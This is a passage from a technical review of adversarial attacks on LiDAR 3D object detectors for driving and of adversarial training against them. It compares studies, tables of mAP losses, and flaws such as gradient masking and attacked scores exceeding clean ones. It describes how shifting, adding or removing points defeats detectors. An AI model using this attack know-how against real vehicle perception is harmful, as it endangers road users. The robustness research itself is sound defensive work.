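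Tao and colleagues also tested random shifts of the same size, a control that Zhang and colleagues' attack tables lack. Random shifts of 1 cm barely affected Cylinder3D, but shifts of 10 cm lowered its mean IoU to 8.7, compared with 5.3 for the ordinary attack. Some of the damage that Zhang and colleagues report at 10 cm may likewise come from the size of the shifts rather than their direction.

### Why PointPillars is so easy to attack

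PointPillars also divides space into cells (vertical columns), but it passes each point through a small network before combining them, so each point has its own gradient. The network's inputs for each point are its coordinates, its return strength, and its offsets from the average of the points in the column and from the column's centre. When Zhang and colleagues retrained PointPillars without the offsets, its mAP ratio at 10 cm rose from 7.3% to 64.3%. Keeping only the offset from the average gave 25.2%, and keeping only the offset from the centre gave 11.6%. Changing the column width made little difference, as the ratio was below 8% at every width from 8 to 20 cm.

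This makes sense given the size of the shift relative to the network's inputs. A 10 cm shift changes a 20 m coordinate by half a per cent, but it is larger than the 8 cm from the centre of a standard column to its edge. Removing the offsets may reduce clean accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues report only ratios for these variants, so we don't know by how much.

### Transferred attacks that beat direct ones

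A good test of a direct attack is to compare it with attacks computed on other networks. Zhang and colleagues shifted the points in KITTI scans to mislead PointRCNN, then ran the other detectors on the altered scans. They also computed shifts on PointNet++, a network they had trained for segmentation. The table gives mAP ratios with shifts limited to 10 cm.

| Target | Direct attack | Computed on PointRCNN | Computed on PointNet++ |
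|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.2% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| Part-A² | 75.1% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| SECOND | 70.8% | 49.8% | 48.1% |
| PDV | 61.6% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| PV-RCNN | 49.8% | 50.7% | 43.2% |
| 3DSSD | 19.1% | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| PointRCNN | 14.4% | – | 56.9% |
| PointPillars | 7.3% | 81.3% | 80.2% |

SECOND loses about half its score to point shifts computed on PointRCNN, but less than a third to shifts computed on SECOND itself. Knowing a detector's parameters should never make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can still use shifts computed on another detector. Since the direct attack does less damage here, it must have missed more harmful shifts within its limit.

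Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this pattern among the signs of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attacker. Seven of the nine published image-classifier defences they examined depended on gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. One cause they describe is an operation without a usable derivative. Assigning points to voxels is such an operation, and it has a similar effect on an attacker even though it wasn't designed as a defence.

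Another of their signs is an attack that doesn't improve when its limit increases. SECOND fell to 53.6 mAP when Zhang and colleagues let added points move by up to 50 cm, but scored 60.4 with a limit of 1 m. Gkillas and colleagues found a similar reversal between 50 and 70 cm. Both groups suggest that a larger limit moves the added points away from the places where they matter. But a larger limit doesn't force the points to move farther, so a well-functioning attack would have kept them close.

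Comparing detectors under the strongest point-moving attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on each at 10 cm is fairer. The attacks include versions with momentum, which carry over part of the previous steps and often transfer better. Under the strongest attack on each detector, Voxel R-CNN keeps 48% of its mAP, SECOND 42% and PV-RCNN 38%, compared with 19% for 3DSSD, 14% for PointRCNN and 7% for PointPillars. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that voxel detectors are generally more robust than point-based ones still holds, but the gap is much smaller than the direct attacks suggest, and a corrected gradient might reduce it further.

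PointPillars, by contrast, has the lowest score under direct attack but resists shifts computed on other networks. Shifts computed on it also have relatively little effect on other detectors. An attacker without access to its parameters would therefore find it a harder target than SECOND.

### A study with the opposite ranking

Chandorkar and colleagues attacked PointPillars, PillarNeSt, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D on nuScenes and Waymo. PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt divide space into columns, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels. FocalFormer3D also has a transformer that searches for objects the earlier stages missed. The table shows the share of car AP that each detector lost.

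| Detector | Points moved, nuScenes | Points moved, Waymo | Points added, nuScenes | Points removed, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5% | 91.0% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9% | 88.5% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | 10.0% | 9.4% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

Here, moving points degrades the voxel detectors most and PointPillars least. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillar-based detectors are more robust to such shifts. They think high-capacity voxel detectors memorise the exact shapes in their training data and fail when these shapes change.

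The dataset alone can't explain the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results, because they also tested PointPillars on Waymo, where it fell from 57.0 to 2.8 mAP, a loss of 95%. Chandorkar and colleagues' version started from a similar clean score of 58.4 but lost only 9.4%. One figure is for all classes and the other only for cars, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

A smaller limit on the shifts could explain why PointPillars lost so little, but it wouldn't explain how the detectors rank. In Zhang and colleagues' Waymo results, PointPillars loses 6% at a limit of 0.5 cm and 13% at 1 cm. SECOND loses at most about 2% at those limits, far below CenterPoint's 91%.

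The choice of attack is a more likely explanation. Chandorkar and colleagues used one that learns to lower the detector's confidence, calculated as the square root of the class probability times the predicted IoU, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one that raises the whole detection loss. Chandorkar and colleagues acknowledge that every attack favours certain designs, and they chose their set so that each detector would face at least one attack suited to it. They describe moving points as particularly effective against voxels, and adding points as particularly effective against pillars. A ranking based on one of these attacks therefore partly measures how well the attack suits each detector.

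The studies also share only one detector, PointPillars, so the newer attack wasn't tested on any of Zhang and colleagues' voxel detectors. CenterPoint finds objects as peaks in a map of likely centres, and an attack can hide an object by flattening its peak. But PillarNeSt finds objects the same way and lost only about 20% of its AP, so this can't be the whole reason.

How a detector combines points may explain the results for added points. PointPillars keeps the highest value of each feature in a column, so one added point can replace the values from all the others. PillarNeSt combines the highest value with an average, which should weaken the effect. It lost 32%, compared with 85% for PointPillars. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, PointPillars lost only 10% when the attack added points, but 164 points may have been too few to affect many cars.

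The dataset probably affects the size of the losses more than their order. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that the voxel detectors lost more on Waymo because its denser scans give an attacker more points to work with. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found their detectors more robust on Waymo and attribute this to the same density. PDV, for example, kept 84% of its mAP on Waymo when points were moved, compared with 62% on KITTI.

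Neither study varied density alone. The scoring rule could also explain the difference Chandorkar and colleagues found, because nuScenes penalizes displaced boxes less than Waymo does.

PointPillars' small losses in the newer study don't show that it is robust to moved points, because a detector's vulnerability is determined by the strongest attack that succeeds against it. The large losses of CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D also make it doubtful that voxels offer much protection. Running both attacks on the same detectors with the same limit would show how much of the remaining difference is real.

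### Pedestrians, nearby objects and black-box attacks

Moving points harms the detection of people more than the detection of cars. In the nuScenes experiment, CenterPoint lost 85.8% of its AP on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, compared with 65.5% on cars, and the other three detectors also lost more on this group. Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate small shifts within the sensor's normal noise, in *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*. These shifts lowered detection performance by 8% to 24% on KITTI and nuScenes, and pedestrians and cyclists were about three times as vulnerable as larger vehicles.

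Chandorkar and colleagues compared attacks on objects within 20 m of the sensor, at 20 to 35 m and at 35 to 50 m. Nearby objects have more points and were usually harder to attack, but attacks that moved points worked about equally well at every distance. Most errors were missed objects rather than false alarms. Even when a detector found an object, it often got the heading wrong, which matters because the driving software uses the heading to predict where a vehicle will go.

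LiDAttack, the black-box attack that failed against CenterPoint in Chandorkar and colleagues' study, repeatedly combines and modifies candidate sets of points and keeps the most damaging ones. It lowered the other detectors' car AP on nuScenes by at most 0.3%. But when Gkillas and colleagues used an attack based on LiDAttack against SECOND on KITTI, mAP fell from 70.4 to 52.5. Their version added 20 points within half a metre of each target's box and queried the detector at most 1,000 times per target. Resistance to black-box attacks therefore also depends on the detector, the dataset and the attack's settings.

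## What does training on gradient-based attacks achieve, and are the gains real?

Adversarial training is meant to counter gradient-based attacks by using the same kind of attack to make training examples. Zhang and colleagues tried it on eight detectors, and all of them then scored higher against an attack that moves points. PointPillars, which had almost stopped working under attack, recovered to 47 mAP. But three of the eight scored far higher under attack than on clean scans, which can't happen if the attack is close to the worst case. Some of the gains are probably real, but the published tests don't show how large they are.

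### Eight detectors before and after training

To save time, Zhang and colleagues generated their training examples with a single gradient step that could move each point by up to 5 cm. The test attack was stronger, with 40 steps and a limit of 10 cm. The team also trained separate detectors on scans with 2% of the points removed and on scans with 164 added points.

The table gives mAP on KITTI. Each arrow goes from the score with standard training to the score with adversarial training. The third column gives the clean-scan scores of the detectors trained on moved points.

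| Detector | Points moved | Clean scans, after training on moved points | Points removed | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 49.3 → 85.0 | 65.6 | 47.3 → 56.8 | 60.4 → 66.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 59.7 → 69.7 | 73.2 | 48.2 → 52.3 | 66.8 → 75.2 |
| PDV | 46.8 → 87.6 | 71.7 | 36.5 → 58.1 | 58.5 → 76.5 |
| Part-A² | 56.2 → 83.3 | 72.7 | 48.3 → 58.4 | 71.5 → 74.2 |
| PV-RCNN | 35.4 → 60.5 | 73.3 | 44.9 → 45.7 | 62.5 → 64.6 |
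| 3DSSD | 13.6 → 34.7 | 69.9 | 41.3 → 40.1 | 59.2 → 36.0 |
| PointRCNN | 10.5 → 38.4 | 70.9 | 49.7 → 52.7 | 56.8 → 30.4 |
| PointPillars | 4.9 → 47.2 | 64.7 | 43.8 → 45.9 | 55.4 → 59.0 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the three detectors most vulnerable to attacks that move points. After training, PointPillars keeps 73% of its clean mAP under attack, PointRCNN 54% and 3DSSD 50%. More varied training data alone doesn't seem to have this effect. Zhang and colleagues also trained the detectors with part-aware augmentation, which drops, swaps and mixes parts of objects and adds random noise. This raised the share of clean mAP that PointPillars keeps only from 7.3% to 9.8%.

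Training helped less against attacks that remove points. The average gain across the eight detectors was about 6 points, and PDV alone accounts for over 40% of the total gain. Four detectors gained less than 3 points or got slightly worse. A detector that has learned to tolerate a 5 cm shift still can't recover a pedestrian whose few points are missing.

Six detectors improved against attacks that add points, but the scores of 3DSSD and PointRCNN fell by 23 and 26 points. Their scores on clean data also collapsed, so the training seems to have failed. The test may also have been too easy. The scores for standard training match those for a 1 m limit on the added points, but a 50 cm limit had done more damage to SECOND and had lowered PDV to 48.3.

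### An attack that improves detection

After adversarial training, SECOND scores 85.0 under attack and 65.6 on clean scans. PDV and Part-A² also score higher under attack than on clean scans, by 16 and 11 points respectively. No detector in the study scores above 77.4 on clean scans, however it was trained. Zhang and colleagues present the scores under attack as a large gain in robustness and do not comment on the fact that they exceed the clean scores.

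A limit of 10 cm also allows the attacker to change nothing. The worst case within the limit must therefore be at least as bad as the clean scan:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le 10\,\text{cm}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\ge\; L(\theta, x, y).$$

Here δᵢ is the shift of the i-th point. Since mAP is not the same thing as the loss, the score under attack could slightly exceed the clean score by accident, but 19 points is too much. An attacker whose changes improved detection would leave the scan alone, so SECOND's true score under attack is at most about 65.6. The gain from 49.3 is therefore at most about 16 points instead of 36.

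The starting score of 49.3 is also too high, because shifts computed on another network had cut the ordinary SECOND to 42% of its clean score, or about 29 mAP. Neither score measures SECOND's worst case, so we can't say how much it gained.

The direction of the attack is one likely cause, although this is an inference that Zhang and colleagues did not test. The attack on voxel detectors uses reversed shifts, which move points along the gradient towards a lower loss. These shifts hurt an ordinary SECOND detector, apparently because they move points into other voxels.

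The attack computes its gradients from the true boxes, so if adversarial training makes SECOND tolerate these jumps, the reversed attack becomes 40 steps of optimisation towards the correct answer. Reversed shifts had already improved detection slightly in an ordinary SECOND with 20 cm voxels.

The results across detectors mostly fit this explanation. Only voxel detectors score above their clean level. PointPillars, PointRCNN and 3DSSD, which can be attacked in the normal direction, stay 17 to 35 points below theirs. Voxel R-CNN is an exception, scoring 3 points below its clean level. A simple check would be to attack each trained detector in both directions and keep the more damaging result for each scan.

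### Label leaking and gradient masking

Research on images offers another explanation for scores above the clean level. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) found that classifiers trained on one-step attacks could become more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which they called label leaking. A one-step attack uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change to the image, and the classifier learns to predict the label from that change.

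The same could happen with LiDAR. The detection loss depends on the true boxes, so the shifts contain information about where the objects are. In a voxel detector, all points in a voxel move in the same direction, which might make the pattern easy to learn.

But there are two reasons to doubt that label leaking was the main cause. First, Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are less predictable, and the test here used an iterative attack with 40 steps. Second, the training shifts may have contained little label information. Zhang and colleagues give a step size of one-thirtieth of the limit for their iterative attacks and no separate value for training. If they also used it in training, the single step moved points by less than 2 mm, and most of the shift came from PGD's random start. Adversarial training would then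 have been close to training on random jitter of up to 5 cm. The study had no random-jitter control, so we can't tell how much the gradient contributed.

A detector trained on one-step attacks may also learn to produce misleading gradients (gradient masking) instead of learning to recognise altered objects. Masking would explain an inflated score, but probably not one far above the clean score, because ineffective shifts should not improve detection by 19 points.

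Masking is therefore a bigger concern for PointPillars, PointRCNN and 3DSSD, whose scores look plausible. One reason for optimism about them is that, of the nine image defences Athalye and colleagues examined, the two that did not depend on gradient masking both used adversarial training. But the better known of the two, by Mądry and colleagues, trained on iterative attacks, and one-step training is easier for a network to exploit.

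Zhang and colleagues report no transfer or gradient-free attacks on their trained detectors. The instructions they published with their code list only three attack scripts, for moving, removing and adding points.

### Better-tested gains in object classifiers

Stronger evidence comes from networks that classify single objects. In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained three such networks on seven-step attacks and tested them on 200-step attacks. Each object had 1,024 points inside a cube two units wide, and the attacks could change each coordinate by up to 0.05. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 classes.

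| Network | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.3% | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| DGCNN | 3.2% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| PCT | 2.3% | 49.1% | 89.7% |

PointNet processes each point separately before combining them, DGCNN compares each point with its neighbours, and PCT is a transformer in which every point can influence every other. Sun and colleagues attribute DGCNN's lead to its use of local shape, which limits how far a disturbance at one point can spread.

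These gains are large, but all three networks still lose 28 to 50 percentage points under attack, which is a more believable result than a detector that improves when attacked.

Sun and colleagues then improved the networks by pre-training them on tasks that need no labels, such as reassembling an object from shuffled pieces. The best versions reached 52.1%, 67.4% and 51.3% accuracy under attack. The pre-trained networks still outperformed ordinary adversarial training when tested with momentum attacks, a different loss function and Auto Attack (a standard set of strong attacks). Accuracy was about 10 points higher under attacks transferred from separately trained copies than under direct attacks, and random noise did little harm. If gradient masking explained the gains, one would expect the transferred attacks to be at least as strong as the direct ones.

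Even here, accuracy was sometimes higher under attack than on clean data. On scanned indoor objects, adversarially trained DGCNN scored 76.2% on clean objects and 77.1% after an attack had removed 100 points. With pre-training, PCT scored 77.8% and 80.1%. These networks had trained on objects with missing points, so they may have become better at recognizing such objects than complete ones. That could explain a gain of one or two percentage points, but it seems unlikely to explain SECOND's gain of 19.

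Classifying one object is also easier than detecting many in a street scene, so the size of these gains may not carry over to detectors.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

Defences that alter the scan before detection show how much a test can overstate robustness. Zhang and colleagues rotated attacked scans by 22.5 degrees, ran the detector and rotated the boxes back. This raised PointPillars from 7.3% to 59.5% of its clean mAP. Enlarging the scan by 2.5% instead raised it to 52.1%, and mirroring the scan raised it to 41.7%.

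Rotation probably works because the attack depends on how points fall into PointPillars' columns. After a rotation, a point lies in a different place within its column and has different neighbours, so a shift computed for the old position loses much of its effect. Rotation helped less with detectors that work on raw points, which have no such columns. PointRCNN, for example, rose from 14.4% to 25.4%.

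An adaptive attack removes nearly all of the benefit of rotation by rotating the scan first and computing its shifts on the rotated points. Averaged over the eight detectors, rotation had raised the mAP ratio from 47% to 60%, and the adaptive attack brought it back to 48%. PointPillars kept 7.7% of its clean mAP under this attack.

Zhang and colleagues justify the adaptive test with Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A fixed rotation has no key, and although random changes are harder to anticipate, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Against this attack, PointPillars scored 6.8% with random noise added to the scan, slightly worse than with no defence. Removing outlying points before detection lowered SECOND's score from 70.8% to 61.4% under an adaptive attack, probably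 because it also removed useful points.

Adversarial training avoids rotation's weakness because it changes the detector's own parameters, which an ordinary white-box attack already uses. Zhang and colleagues' instructions are to run each attack on a chosen model file, so they probably recomputed the attacks for every trained detector. But an adaptive attacker also has to find a better way to search if training has made the gradients misleading.

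### Training against changes of size

A narrower threat is easier to test thoroughly. In *ScAR*, Lu and Radha (2023) attacked detectors by making objects larger or smaller, then trained detectors to resist this. The simplest version of the attack rescales every object by the same factor. Another tries a list of factors for each object and picks the smallest change that pushes the detector's box below an IoU of 0.7. This version needs only the detector's output, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

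The IoU threshold explains much of the damage. If an object grows by 10% in each dimension and the predicted box stays the same, their IoU is at most 1/1.1³, or 0.75, which can still pass. At 20%, it is at most 1/1.2³, or 0.58, which fails. As with cars from another country, the detector may find the object but get no credit because its box is the wrong size.

Lu and Radha make five rescaled versions of each KITTI scan for training. They choose the scaling factors so that object sizes spread evenly over a range around the average instead of clustering near it. Despite its name, *Scaling Adversarial Robustness* is closer to simulated augmentation than to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, because it doesn't use an optimiser to search for the detector's errors.

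The table gives SECOND's percentage recall on KITTI at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The last three rows use the attack that searches for a factor for each object.

| Change to the objects | Standard training | Trained on sizes within 20% of average | Trained on sizes within 40% of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40% smaller | 0.0 | 0.1 | 49.1 |
| All 20% smaller | 17.5 | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| All 20% larger | 48.6 | 70.3 | 74.1 |
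| All 40% larger | 7.4 | 21.8 | 66.2 |
| Searched, up to 10% | 54.2 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Searched, up to 20% | 14.3 | 59.9 | 66.0 |
| Searched, up to 40% | 3.9 | 21.0 | 64.3 |

Training works well only within the range of sizes it covers. A detector trained on sizes within 20% of the average finds almost nothing when objects shrink by 40%. Training on the wider range raises average precision on objects enlarged by 20% from 19.4 to 75.6 for SECOND and from 26.8 to 72.4 for PointPillars.

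The wider range also helped on other datasets. With a search of up to 40%, SECOND's recall rose from 6.5% to 32.2% on Waymo and from 2.0% to 24.6% on nuScenes. The narrower range was less reliable and lowered recall on Waymo from 12.9% to 8.6% against an attack that makes the overall distribution of sizes very different from that of the training data.

These gains are more convincing than those against attacks that move points. A search over a single number can be nearly exhaustive, and the scores in the last column fall steadily as the search widens, as expected. The size of the improvement is less certain because Lu and Radha trained all detectors without the usual augmentation, including object sampling. A standard detector trained on mildly rescaled scans might have started from a better score. The training also covers only changes in size, and they did not test whether it helps when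 individual points move.

### A method that measures the effect of perturbations

Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, add a penalty to adversarial training. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They penalise the mutual information between a perturbation ρ and the network's output y′, because in their derivation it limits the average increase in error:

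$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Delta P_e] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(\rho; y')}.$$

ΔPₑ is how much the perturbation changes the probability of error. If the output contains no information about the perturbation, the right-hand side is zero and the probability of error should not increase.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the derivation compares the output under one perturbation with the average output over all perturbations, not with the output on clean data. A detector that failed in the same way under every perturbation would have zero mutual information and still make many errors. The ordinary prediction loss, which remains part of training, has to prevent this. The bound also applies only to the average over the perturbations used, so a rare perturbation could still be very harmful.

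Training with the penalty alone made the networks forget what they had learned, so Darabi and colleagues introduce it gradually. They report mAP gains of 5% to 10% under attack for three detectors, PointPillars, SECOND and TED, on KITTI. For pedestrians under an iterative gradient attack, TED improved from 55.8% to 66.3%. These gains are smaller than most in the eight-detector study and perhaps more realistic, but they still depend on how well each attack searches for inputs that fool the detector.

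### Stronger tests for trained detectors

A longer attack is the easiest addition. Raising the number of steps from 40 to several hundred, with several random starts, should lower the score until it levels off. If the score keeps falling, the shorter attack had not found the worst case. The attacker should also keep the most damaging scan so far, counting the original as a candidate, so that the attack can't improve detection.

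Evaluators should also raise the perturbation budget, since a working attack does at least as much damage with a larger one. With a large enough budget, the points can move so far that no detector could find the objects, so a score that stays high there suggests the attack is broken. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained detectors at only one budget per attack, so their results can't reveal such a failure.

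Transfer attacks can expose misleading gradients, but only if they harm the detector before adversarial training. Shifts computed on PointRCNN would be a useful test for SECOND but a poor one for PointPillars, which mostly resisted them without any defence. Shifts computed on an ordinarily trained PointPillars, or on a second adversarially trained copy, would test PointPillars better.

LiDAttack, a gradient-free attack, barely affected the ordinary nuScenes detectors of Chandorkar and colleagues, so resisting it would be weak evidence that an adversarially trained detector is more robust. A more informative test would use a gradient-free attack that clearly harms the same detector before adversarial training. It would also include random shifts of the same size, to show how much damage occurs without a search.

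An attack can also target the features inside the network instead of the final loss. One attack in the study by Chandorkar and colleagues weakens the features that matter most for detection and strengthens those that matter least. On nuScenes, it cut CenterPoint's AP on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 42%. It might still succeed against a detector whose training has made only the gradient of the detection loss misleading.

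Published results from such a set of tests on adversarially trained LiDAR detectors seem to be rare, even in 2026. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adversarial augmentation for future detectors, but their main results concern existing ones. The toolkit from Gkillas and colleagues should make this testing easier. It leaves a detector in its own software environment and uses only its outputs and gradients, so the same white-box and black-box attacks can run on any detector. It would be well suited to comparing SECOND and PointPillars before and after adversarial training.

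*SABER* (2025) tests adversarial training on BEVDet, a camera-based 3D object detector. It fine-tunes BEVDet on data in which 20-step PGD examples replace a tenth of the originals, then tests it on scenes containing an adversarial object optimised on the original BEVDet. Because this is a transfer attack, a detector that resisted it could still fail against an object optimised on its own parameters.

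## How much clean accuracy does robust training cost, and why?

Most scans a detector processes on the road are ordinary, so developers have to weigh any gain in robustness against a loss of clean accuracy. In published experiments, training on scans with shifted points usually lowers clean mAP by 1 to 4 points. Training on scans with missing points, or scans that each contain one deformed car, barely lowers it. The loss seems to depend more on whether the detector still trains on unaltered objects than on how strong the alterations are.

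### Is the cost unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification task in which robustness always costs accuracy. The classifier has to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

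Suppose p is 0.95, d is 900 and η is 0.1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore relies on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 moves the average of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1 when y is +1, so the classifier that averages them is almost always wrong. The strong feature would have to change by more than 1 to switch sign, so the classifier that uses only this feature still scores 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

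They also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce, because the altered examples then work as ordinary augmentation. This may matter for LiDAR, since the usual KITTI training split has only 3,712 scans.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), by a different Zhang from the LiDAR study, splits a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

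$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The training method in the paper, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} L(f(x),f(x'))\right].$$

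The first term rewards correct answers on clean examples. The second penalises any change in the answer when the input changes by up to ε, whether or not the answer was correct. On CIFAR10 photographs, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that real data force this trade-off. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they point out that if an attacker can change an example by at most ε, and examples of different classes always differ by more than 2ε, then no altered example of one class can match an altered example of another. A classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness must then exist. In CIFAR10, the two closest training images of different classes differ by 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual ε is 0.031,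 so any difference of more than 0.062 would be enough.

The two results don't conflict, because the classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' example but not in CIFAR10. But we can prove that a good classifier exists without knowing how to find it from limited data. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to training methods, which produce networks whose output changes too abruptly or that generalise poorly to test images. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, improved generalisation.

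### What carries over to detection?

None of the three papers deals with bounding boxes, and the argument from separated classes needs some changes before it applies to boxes. If an attacker moves every point on a car 10 cm forward, the scan looks almost identical to that of a car standing 10 cm further forward. No detector could recover the original position, so the attacker can turn one scan into another with a different correct answer.

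A car or pedestrian box that is misplaced by 10 cm along its length still passes the IoU threshold. For a car 4.6 m long, the IoU is 4.5/4.7, or 0.96. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.8 m long, it is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which is above the 0.5 threshold.

Attacks that remove points create a more serious overlap. Removing 2% of a 70,000-point scan deletes 1,400 points, enough to erase several distant objects completely. The scan then matches one of an empty stretch of road, so no training method can make a detector find the missing objects.

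The split into natural and boundary error applies to the number of missed objects at a fixed confidence threshold, because every object the detector misses under the worst attack is either one it also misses on the clean scan or one it finds only there. The split doesn't apply to mAP, which is not an average over examples.

Detectors also seem to use features that are informative but fragile, like the weak ones in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. The offsets that PointPillars calculates within each column are a good candidate, because removing them made the detector much more robust. Measuring whether removing them also reduces clean accuracy would test the theory directly.

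### Clean losses after training on attacks

The next table shows how adversarial training changed each detector's clean mAP on KITTI in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector | Clean mAP, standard training | Trained on moved points | Trained on removed points | Trained on added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | −4.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 74.4 | −1.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
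| PDV | 75.9 | −4.3 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 | −2.2 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 | −35.5 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −35.7 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | −2.5 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

Training on scans with moved points lowered clean mAP for seven of the eight detectors, and by 1.9 points on average across all eight. Training on scans with removed points raised the average by 0.6. A scan with missing points looks much like one of more distant or partly hidden objects, which may be why removing points does so little harm. Moving points several centimetres in every direction roughens flat surfaces in a way rarely seen in ordinary scans.

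PV-RCNN improved with all three kinds of training, which suggests that its starting score was low. Zhang and colleagues used publicly available trained detectors where they could and trained the others themselves, so some of the differences in the table may come from different training runs. Because they didn't repeat standard training to measure this variation, changes of a point or two are uncertain.

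After training on added points, PointRCNN fell from 72.6 to 36.9 and 3DSSD from 71.5 to 36.0. These drops are too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues do not explain them, but the way they generated the training scans suggests a possible cause.

The training attack copies the 164 points that most affect the detection loss and moves each copy by at most 5 cm. Many of these points probably lie on objects, so the detector could learn to find objects by looking for closely spaced pairs of points. A detector that relied on such pairs would fail on clean scans, which don't contain them, and under the test attack, which can move the copies much farther.

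This would also explain why only the two detectors that work purely on raw points collapsed. In a voxel detector, a copy that stays in the same voxel only slightly changes the average, and in PointPillars it hardly changes the highest value in the column.

### Balancing clean and adversarial losses

To reduce the clean loss, Zhang and colleagues propose balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT). It trains on the clean and the altered version of each scan and gives more weight to whichever is currently harder for the detector. It first converts the two losses into shares that add up to 1:

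$$p_{\text{clean}} = \frac{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\text{adv}}}}, \qquad p_{\text{adv}} = 1 - p_{\text{clean}}.$$

The version with the lower loss gets the larger share. BAFT then calculates a raw weight for each version and scales the two weights so that they also add up to 1:

$$\tilde w_k = -(1-p_k)^{\gamma}\log p_k + \zeta, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tilde w_k}{\tilde w_{\text{clean}}+\tilde w_{\text{adv}}}.$$

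The index k stands for "clean" or "adv". The exponent γ, set to 2, reduces the weight of the easier version, while the constant ζ, set to 0.5, keeps that weight from becoming very small when the losses differ. The detector then trains on the weighted sum

$$L_{\text{total}} = w_{\text{clean}}L_{\text{clean}} + w_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}.$$

For example, a clean loss of 0.5 and an adversarial loss of 1.5 give shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The raw weights are then 0.52 and 1.20, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70. Losses of 5.5 and 6.5 would give the same weights, because only the difference between the losses matters.

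The table compares the results for training on moved points, with shifts of up to 10 cm in the test attack.

| Detector | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarial | Clean, BAFT | Attacked, adversarial | Attacked, BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 74.4 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PDV | 75.9 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 76.6 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
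| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 47.2 | 44.9 |

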